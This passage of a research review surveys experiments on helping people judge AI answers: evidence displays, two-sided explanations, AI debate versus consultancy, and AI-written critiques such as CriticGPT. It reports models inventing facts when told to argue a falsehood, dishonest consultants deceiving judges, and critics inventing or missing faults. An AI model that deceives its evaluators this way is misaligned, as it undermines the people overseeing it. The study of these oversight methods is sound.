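The middle row shows that hiding the recommendation alone cut overreliance by 20 points, but people also stopped reaching many of the AI's right answers. Adding the evidence about the other two prices restored most of those right answers without raising overreliance. So the evidence improved discernment here. With it, people matched the AI's right answers 22 points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 8 points when they saw a recommendation. All three groups took about the same time.

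Miller's prediction was only half right, since underreliance rose from 18% to 24% instead of falling. The evidence could also mislead people. One house had sold for a high price, but every feature supported a medium price and the evidence was strongly against a high one. In a follow-up in which participants explained their choices, everyone who saw this evidence chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reported a less encouraging result from 375 people in Germany. Participants estimated the probability that each of four real people earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age, education and whether the person smoked. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, participants could click one button to see the evidence for an above-median income and another to see the evidence against it.

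| What people saw | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 |
| AI's probability only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 |

Lower is better, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). The design Kornowicz expected to do best had the worst average.

Kornowicz describes people's engagement with the evidence as superficial, but of the 91 people with buttons, 57 opened both sides for all four cases. It is less clear how they used what they read. When describing their decisions afterwards, they named 1.6 of the 20 facts on average, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. They may have relied on the AI's summary to weigh the evidence, even though it made no recommendation.

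Several differences could explain why one experiment found a benefit and the other did not:

- The house-price AI was wrong on half the cases, so there was a lot of overreliance to remove. The income model was right on about three-quarters. On the house-price figures, evidence without a recommendation could improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong at least a quarter of the time, even if everyone who rejected a wrong price had picked the right one.
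- Le and colleagues' recommendation was a bare category, while Kornowicz's was a probability, which already told people how sure the model was.
- The house-price task had three options. With only two, anything that supports one answer counts equally against the other, so evidence about the second answer adds nothing new.
- People had to ask for the income evidence, and had 20 facts to consider instead of six.

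Kornowicz also collected only four judgements from each person, which makes the scores noisy, so an improvement as small as the one Le and colleagues found (0.023 on the Brier score) would have been hard to detect. But Le and colleagues had no group working without AI, so their experiment can't show whether the evidence helped people judge better than they would have alone.

Benk and Miller (2026) also found no gain in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, they asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation were as accurate as everyone else, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

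Recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people wanted before they reported a theme, even when people could also explore other interpretations. Showing evidence without a recommendation left this threshold about where it was without AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but whether it is one depends on people's starting threshold. Participants without AI were very cautious and missed themes more readily than they reported false ones, so a lower threshold may have brought them closer to a neutral standard. Caution may still be better in the forensic work that Benk and Miller have in mind, where a false match could implicate an innocent person.

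Miller intended the proposal for experts, but there is little evidence on how well it works for them. In *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), 16 spine surgeons and radiologists diagnosed difficult X-rays, then looked again with image maps supporting opposite diagnoses. Experienced doctors became more accurate on the complex cases (p = 0.045), while less experienced ones benefited less. No group looked again without the maps, so some of the gain may have come from looking twice. In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 16 orthopaedic doctors, showing an explanation for each possible diagnosis raised confidence without notably improving accuracy. The researchers count the extra confidence as a benefit, but it made the doctors' calibration worse unless they had been too unsure before.

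### False balance

Showing two arguments of similar length and polish can suggest that a question is open when the evidence is lopsided. Journalists call this false balance. A model that must argue for a falsehood can invent a fact, as ChatGPT did about Torre's ranking, or reason badly from a true one, as it did about Neptune's moons.

The case against an answer can also list mistakes that someone might make, without showing that the AI made them. Almost any right answer is open to this kind of objection. In one of Palod and colleagues' problems, the AI gave the right value for an integral. The case against its answer was that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, or get −1 instead of 1 in a later step. The AI had made neither error, but a reader who can't do the calculation would have to guess whether it had.

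Sometimes the model fails to make the case it was assigned. When ChatGPT had to argue that only one original sled from *Citizen Kane* had been verified, it declared the claim true but mentioned that there was more than one. In several other cases it conceded that the opposite side was right. Of the reasons readers gave for their decisions, 26.9% were that both arguments pointed to the same answer. A failed argument is a useful clue, but designers can't rely on it, since a model that is better at following instructions may write a smoother case for the falsehood.

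The main reply to the worry about false balance is that the truth should be easier to defend. Someone arguing honestly can cite real facts that fit together, while someone arguing dishonestly has to distort or omit something. Some evidence supports this. When people in the fact-checking experiment chose correctly between two arguments, they often said that the right side was more thorough or that the wrong side contained errors. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared models' explanations with the words that a simple text classifier treated as evidence. Explanations of correct predictions contained more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones than explanations of wrong predictions. But those models were defending their own answers, not a falsehood they had been told to defend, and the study didn't test whether readers could tell the difference.

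In the fact-checking experiment, people who read both sides chose the true one 73% of the time when ChatGPT's own verdict was right, but only 56% when it was wrong, slightly better than chance. This makes sense, because whatever misled ChatGPT also affected the arguments it wrote. When the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed, its verdicts were right only 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.4% otherwise, and the argument for the truth had less evidence to cite. The house with deceptive evidence is an extreme example. The model can therefore defend the truth most easily when it already has the facts, which is when users least need a second argument.

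*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes an experiment in which doctors and medical students see two competing diagnoses, each with an argument that the researchers have written to be persuasive. This would remove most of the correct diagnosis's natural advantage. For some participants, one system presents both diagnoses, while for others, two rival systems each defend one. The team was still collecting data in 2025.

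Two conflicting arguments can be useful even when neither is trustworthy, because the reader can see which point to check. The arguments about Torre differed on whether he ranked third or fifth, which a reader with the relevant passage could have settled in seconds. Si and colleagues showed passages beside one-sided explanations but never beside two-sided ones, so they did not test whether conflicting arguments help people find the relevant sentence.

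## Debates between two models

ChatGPT wrote its two arguments about Joe Torre's ranking separately, so the one that correctly put Torre fifth contained no mention of the other's claim that he was third. Readers had to notice the conflict and settle it themselves. In a debate, the two opposing models read each other's arguments and reply before the judge decides. If one debater makes a false claim, the other has a reason to point it out.

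### What the judge sees

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed online participants debates about little-known points of science and technology. One debate concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. It went as follows:

1. The judge chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The true statement was that the United States banned these flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable.
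2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, each defended the statement that the researchers had assigned to it. In the first round, neither could see the other's argument. One cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and a 1973 ban prompted by sonic booms. The other replied to the opposing statement that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist".
3. In the second and third rounds, each debater read the earlier rounds and responded in up to 100 words.
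4. The judge chose a statement again and gave a new confidence rating.

A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this debate immediately. Carro and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, so other judges have to work out which debater is inventing facts.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it before deciding. They assign the consultant the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong answer in the rest.

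### Why lying might be harder than exposing a lie

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Its central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one part that fails.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses a question about where to go on holiday as its main example. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration relevant to the choice, but can check a claim about passport times. The debate follows one line of argument until it reaches a claim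 the judge can settle, and each debater has an incentive to choose the line most damaging to the other.

A counting example shows how much a weak judge might achieve through debate. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to 1,048,576, and the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice told the truth, Bob can never find a false count. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that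 a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

People are not perfect judges, and the argument depends on several premises about them:

- The judge can give up a false belief. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's reply may rest on facts that both debaters know and the judge rejects. Psychologists call the tendency to rate arguments by whether one agrees with their conclusions belief bias.
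- The judge can check the final step, even when it contains unfamiliar terms.
- The judge treats one exposed flaw as decisive, and isn't won over by a more moving point that the opponent left unanswered.

Irving and colleagues think judges are good enough above some threshold of skill, but do not know whether people reach it. If people don't, the paper suggests training them, taking a majority vote of several judges, or keeping debate for questions on which people judge well.

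The debaters must also be about equally strong, or the better one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Even equal strength may not be enough, because the honest debater may face what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as obfuscated arguments, in which it can't efficiently find the false step and can do no better than guess. In the prime-number example, Bob would know that the total was wrong but not which half to challenge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likewise warns that a compelling lie, supported by misleading arguments, may defeat the correct answer.

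Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method rather than a user interface. In their proposal, people judge debates while the model is being trained, and the trained model can then answer without debating. The debaters also choose their own positions and may agree, whereas most experiments assign one debater a false answer to defend. A user who reads a debate before accepting an answer therefore relies on only part of the original proposal, the idea that a rival's objections help a person judge.

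### Early experiments and hidden stories

The first experiments, from 2022 to 2024, had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues tried one-turn and two-turn debates written by people, on hard questions about long stories, and neither made judges significantly more accurate, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not see the story, but debaters could show them short, verified quotes from it. Judges were right 84% of the time with skilled human debaters and 74% with consultancy, but 78% and 80% when GPT-4 served as both debater and consultant. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger models in a similar set-up and reported that human judges reached 88%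 accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. The hidden story helps explain these gains, since the debaters supplied facts the judges could not get otherwise. Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges and added tasks without hidden texts, such as mathematics and logic. On those, debate still beat consultancy but was little or no better than letting the judge model answer alone. Where there was a text, judge models did best when they could read it themselves.

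### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people on a subject they already had views about, unlike the story experiments, whose participants had no prior views about the characters. The researchers recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. Mainstream beliefs did not guarantee right answers, because the claims were narrow. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

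GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources. Judges could ask questions during the three rounds. Each format had 448 sessions of about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

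Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, with an improvement of 15.2 percentage points. That figure is the gap between their final accuracy with debate (71.1%) and with consultancy (55.9%). Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The groups differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

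Much of the harm to judges' accuracy came from consultants who argued for the wrong answer. When mainstream judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they gave it up in 46 of 76 sessions. Sceptical judges did so in 25 of 64. In a statistical model that allowed for each person judging several claims, there was no clear evidence that debate's advantage depended on prior belief (p = 0.13), so the difference between the two groups is not firm evidence that sceptics resist persuasion better.

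### Judges outside their expertise

Carro and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which judges knew little about the subject and had only weak opinions. The ten topics included bioprinted organs, black-hole images and mirror-image molecules. They recruited about 690 people across five experiments and kept 507 responses after exclusions. Each person in the debate experiments judged one debate. Roughly half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

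| Format | People | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this extreme if the format had no effect. The p-value for the first row is based only on the people who changed their answers. After the debate, 19 switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 1,000. Because researchers who run many tests will get some low p-values by chance, Carro and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The corrected value of 0.028 is still below the usual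 cut-off of 0.05.

People in consultancy changed their minds more often than the debate judges did, but in no consistent direction, as 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

The debate result is less impressive than the p-value suggests. Debate raised judges' accuracy from below chance to slightly above it, with 53 of 92 judges ending up right, a total that random guessing could plausibly produce. Among those who started with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, a large gain that still left most of them wrong. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve. In groups this small, chance could explain the difference between the final scores of 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy.

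The third row shows a test of whether judges learned something general. After a debate about the 1970s ban, for example, the final question might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit carried over, because final accuracy was almost the same as in the ordinary debate group, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The 58.4% accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two debate groups could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The adjusted p-value of 1.0 doesn't prove that nothing carried over, either. Without the correction, it would be about 0.14.

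Carro and colleagues also tested a version of the majority vote that Irving and colleagues had suggested. They sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three, each of which had read the same debate, and counted their votes. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the share of groups that were right rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (adjusted p = 0.028). With a simple majority, the share rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, so after the debate, weighting by confidence added only two correct groups out of 72.

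The researchers formed these groups after collecting the data, so the members never met or knew that they were voting. In a separate experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room. Reading the debate brought them to 63.0%, and they were at 62.2% after the discussion. The voting result is of little help to an individual user unless the interface can find two other people to read the same debate.

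### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. However, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a poor stand-in for an assistant that is usually right, and easy to outperform. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

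Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of training by human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound right even when it is wrong. A consultant told to defend a false answer imitates such a model. Having the consultant defend the right answer half the time also makes the comparison with debate fair in one respect. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, the same as one who picks a debater at random. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by always agreeing.

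Those reasons apply to research on training future AI systems. Someone designing a screen for today's users needs to know what happens at an ordinary error rate. Rahman and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate, because they report the results separately for right and wrong consultants. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and in 37% when it was wrong. Changing the mix of right and wrong consultants gives the following:

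| How often the consultant is right | Accuracy from always agreeing with it | Accuracy from questioning it | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

Judges do better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant is wrong half the time, but consultancy works better once the consultant is right more than about 70% of the time. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, judges would make 21 mistakes per 100 claims, about 14 of them by rejecting correct advice. They would make only 10 mistakes if they accepted everything the consultant said.

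The estimate assumes that people would behave the same way with a better consultant. If they knew its record, they would probably trust it more, and so accept more of its right answers but also more of its wrong ones. An assistant's own mistakes are also likely to fall on harder questions than mistakes assigned at random. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, judge models accepted a wrong answer more often when the consultant had chosen it than when the researchers had assigned it.

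That experiment comes closest to a direct test. In "open" consultancy, the model argued for the answer it thought correct, and it was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. In "open" debate, one debater defended that same answer and a second attacked it. Judges were much more accurate with debate when the chosen answer was wrong, but somewhat less accurate when it was right. Overall, judges did better with consultancy on the questions with hidden texts. On the others, the strongest judge did about equally well with either format, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. The judges were all AI models, so people might respond differently.

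A test with people could use the same design. One group would see an assistant's answer and reasons, and the other would see one copy of the model defend that answer while another attacked it. Judging by Kenton and colleagues' results, people who saw the debate would catch more of the assistant's errors but be talked out of some of its right answers, as happened with two-sided explanations in the fact-checking experiment. Reporting results separately for the assistant's right and wrong answers would let designers calculate the overall effect of debate for any error rate.

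The 50% error rate is realistic in one situation, when two drafts from the same model disagree on a two-option question. An interface could show a single answer when the drafts agree and start a debate when they conflict. But the drafts would conflict mainly on questions where the model is unsure, so the honest debater might have little evidence to offer. Errors that the model repeats in every draft would also never trigger a debate.

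In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges took about 11 minutes to gain seven points over their own first answers. By the checking rule, that time is worth spending only if a mistake would waste more than about 160 minutes (11 ÷ 0.069). The office worker who would lose an hour over a wrong figure would do better to look it up.

### What debate does to confidence

Debate seems to improve people's calibration more reliably than their accuracy. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so judges who had questioned a consultant would have done better to ignore the conversation and give that answer every time. Judges who had read a debate scored only slightly better than this baseline.

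The confidence ratings in Carro and colleagues' experiment show a similar contrast:

| Format | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 58.2 | 67.9 | +16.3 points |
| Consultancy | 57.4 | 73.4 | −2.5 points |

Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate. Debate raised confidence less and also improved accuracy, although judges still seemed overconfident for a group that was right 57.6% of the time. The confidence scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 68 does not exactly mean a 68% chance of being right. The chat-room discussions raised confidence by another five points without improving accuracy. Talking to people who have read the same debate adds no new evidence, though it may feel like confirmation.

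Judges' confidence after a debate gives some indication of whether they are right. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time, and judges were underconfident overall. These judges had verified quotes to rely on. Carro and colleagues' judges did not, and only 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75 were right, compared with 61% of the whole sample. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased this to only 75%. An interface could still send a question to someone else when a judge's confidence is low, but high confidence is not enough to justify skipping a check.

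The surest judges are often the most overconfident. Rahman and colleagues saw the largest excess above 80% confidence, in both formats. In Michael and colleagues' debates, which also used verified quotes, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. Those judges competed on a leaderboard that punished such mistakes heavily:

Score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

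A judge who gives 90% confidence to an answer scores −0.15 if it is right and −3.32 if it is wrong. A judge who stops at the start with 50% on each answer scores −1. Judges of debates between people did slightly better than that, averaging −0.89. Judges questioning human consultants averaged −1.24, even though they were right 74% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of that −1.24, so confident errors must be the main cause of the low score.

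In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before the other debater could reply to their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. This would be easy to build into an interface, and it would slow users down just after an argument has persuaded them.

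Whether a model's persuasiveness helps or hurts the judge's accuracy depends on whether an opponent can respond. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the extra skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. More persuasive consultants, which argue without an opponent, made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy, across a wider range of tasks, but only slightly.

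Experiments with human consultants and judges suggest that a skilled liar can often deceive a judge when nobody argues the other side. In Michael and colleagues' study, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4, which was bad at defending wrong answers. In about half of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Models have become far more capable since 2023, so GPT-4's low rate offers little reassurance about current models.

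A debate protects the judge only if the honest side can prove its point. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified quotes, a debater could invent a consistent alternative story, and a judge who has not read the original could not detect it. The debate about supersonic flight comes close to this situation. One side cites Concorde, the other denies that any reliable supersonic airliner existed, and nothing on the screen shows who is right. A link to a trustworthy source would help the judge more than another round of debate.

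The experiments also leave out part of the original proposal, in which Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits that a question can't be answered with confidence and successfully defends that view. In the holiday example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, and Bob would have to show a clear advantage for one of them. In the experiments, each debater must defend an assigned answer, so neither can argue this, and the judge must pick a side even when both arguments are weak. A third debater arguing that the evidence doesn't settle the question would give judges a reason to stay unsure, but Irving and colleagues warn that such a debater might win every time.

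## AI-written critiques of a draft

An AI critic reads a draft and lists the faults in it, and the user decides whether each fault is real. Unlike a debater, which has to defend the answer it is given even if that answer is false, a critic has no answer to defend.

### Checking a named fault

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic model. A user had asked ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT's critique was that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. A programmer can confirm this in seconds, because the path "/safedir_old/passwords" begins with the right characters but leads to a different folder. Without the critique, a programmer would have to read every line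 and think about how someone might abuse the code.

The case for critiques is that checking a flaw someone has pointed out can take less effort than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the idea in computer science that checking a proposed solution can be much easier than finding one. A critique may also make the user think the draft is more likely to be wrong.

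If an AI critic invents a fault, it wastes the user's time, and a user who can't tell may "correct" a sound draft. Missing a real fault can be worse, because a draft that has passed a review looks safer than an unreviewed one. The critic is most likely to miss a fault when it has the same knowledge gaps as the model that wrote the draft.

### Early experiments at OpenAI

Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They asked people to list as many faults as they could in summaries of long passages. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model. To measure missed faults, the researchers had other people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Those writers later judged whether the critiques of their summaries were valid.

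| Measure | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which people found a fault | 54% | 78% |

With AI-written critiques to help them, people found many more of the hidden flaws but still missed more than half. Their own critiques were about as likely to be valid as without help, but they submitted more of them, so the number of invalid critiques rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Most of the additional faults were minor, and most were things the summary had left out.

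The model had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, so it was bound to invent some faults. It also failed to mention some faults that it could detect. When asked only whether a summary was flawed, it did better than its critiques suggested, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would earn high ratings. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

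Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than those of people working alone, but no more than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people working alone. So the contractors helped mainly by deleting some, but not all, of the bad comments.

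Longer critiques catch more real bugs but contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

Predicted quality rating + *k* × number of passages criticised

A larger *k* favours longer critiques. The researchers did not know which setting would help people most. They described the rate of invented bugs as still "quite high".

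The researchers also ran the critic on answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favours the critic because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged. No one independently established that the lower ratings were deserved, so a persuasive false criticism would have counted as a success.

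### How often critics invent faults now

Current models catch nearly all the bugs in some tests of code review, so false alarms have become the larger problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) projects the results for 100 programs, ten of which have bugs. A reviewer that gives only a verdict would reject 9.9 of the ten buggy programs and 3.3 of the 90 correct ones. One that also explains the fault and proposes a fix would reject just as many buggy programs, but 5.3 correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also reports that models systematically find fault with code that meets its requirements, including when the prompt asks for explanations and fixes.

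In this projection, about 35% of the explained rejections (5.3 out of 15.2) would be false alarms. That share depends heavily on how often the writer makes mistakes. If only one program in 100 had a bug and the reviewer behaved the same way, it would reject about one buggy program and nearly six correct ones. As models write better code, a growing share of the faults users see will be false alarms unless reviewers improve too, and users may learn to ignore the critiques.

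In the same projection, only about one approved program in 850 would have a bug, so an approval would be strong evidence. But someone had planted many of the bugs in this test in working code, and a critic may spot those more easily than a misunderstanding that runs through the whole program.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from ordinary software projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the AI's suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI's developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments from the company's own AI reviewer, which prioritises avoiding false alarms over catching every bug. Neither figure measures accuracy, because developers can ignore a valid comment or act on a false one.

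Even valid comments can draw attention away from more important faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with or without an AI-written review. The AI's review increased the number of minor issues they found but not the number of serious ones, and it did not make them faster or more confident.

### A draft that looks vetted

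A critic that wrongly approves a draft can leave the user worse off than no critic at all. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs, and a third had only an AI-written explanation. The instructions told the third group that "a different AI" would check the answer, but the researchers had prompted this AI to justify each answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway.

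| What people saw | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the averages imply that people caught only about 41% of the wrong answers with the AI explanation, compared with 74% with the article and 81% with the paragraphs. They accepted nearly all the right answers with the explanation, which almost made up for the missed errors. Sensitivity (*d′*) works out at between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, so the explanation mainly made people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong.

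If people behaved the same way at other error rates, they would be more accurate with the explanation than with the article only when fewer than about 18% of answers were wrong. People rated the explanation no more trustworthy than the article or the paragraphs, but seeing it raised their trust in the AI that wrote the answers from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a checker that tried to reach the right verdict on sentences from Gemini's answers. A critic told to look for faults would presumably have objected more often. The checker broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted the evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output. The main results come from 280 sentences on which the checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5%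 of the time.

People were right 69.3% of the time without the checker and 73.3% of the time when they saw its search results and quoted evidence but not its reasoning or verdict. This display raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0% with the display, 61.5% without). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right but lowered it significantly below the unaided level when the checker was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall.

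By a later round, the participants had practised and were better at the task unaided, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the checker's full output, with its reasoning, verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than having no help. That result applies to sentences the checker was unsure about, where its verdict was least reliable. Across all 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time. Accepting its confident verdicts and deciding the rest by majority vote among several people who had the evidence raised accuracy to 91.3%.

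Relying on one critique may also make readers' opinions more alike. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper based on the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish anything, but agreement among readers of one critique is weaker evidence than agreement among people who each read the paper themselves.

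### Critics with the writer's blind spots

A model can miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't apply it to its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests for the second problem by placing the same error either in the model's own output or in text attributed to someone else. Models often corrected errors in text attributed to someone else but left identical errors in their own output. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4% on this measure. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% for 14 open models, and notes that adding the word "Wait" to the output reduced it by 89.3%.

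This kind of blind spot should be fairly easy to avoid, because an interface can give the draft to a fresh copy of the model and present it as someone else's work. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) says that OpenAI's writer and reviewer are part of the same Codex model and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer have been positive. But Trębacz warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much.

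A fresh copy of the model does not help if it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), models read two of their own drafts, wrote a critique and gave a final answer. When both drafts were wrong, a small Qwen model found the right answer 1.1% of the time and a small Gemma model 13.6%. When only one draft was right, the Qwen model answered correctly 55.5% of the time and the Gemma model 42.3%. The Gemma model also gave a wrong answer in over a third of cases where both drafts were right.

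Wen and colleagues then tested whether people could use such critiques. Chinese graduates answered exam questions after reading either two drafts from a Qwen model or the same two drafts with two critiques from the same model.

| Questions and model | Accuracy with two drafts | With two drafts and two critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, large model | 68.8% | 70.3% |
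| English, small model | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, large model | 67.2% | 64.1% |

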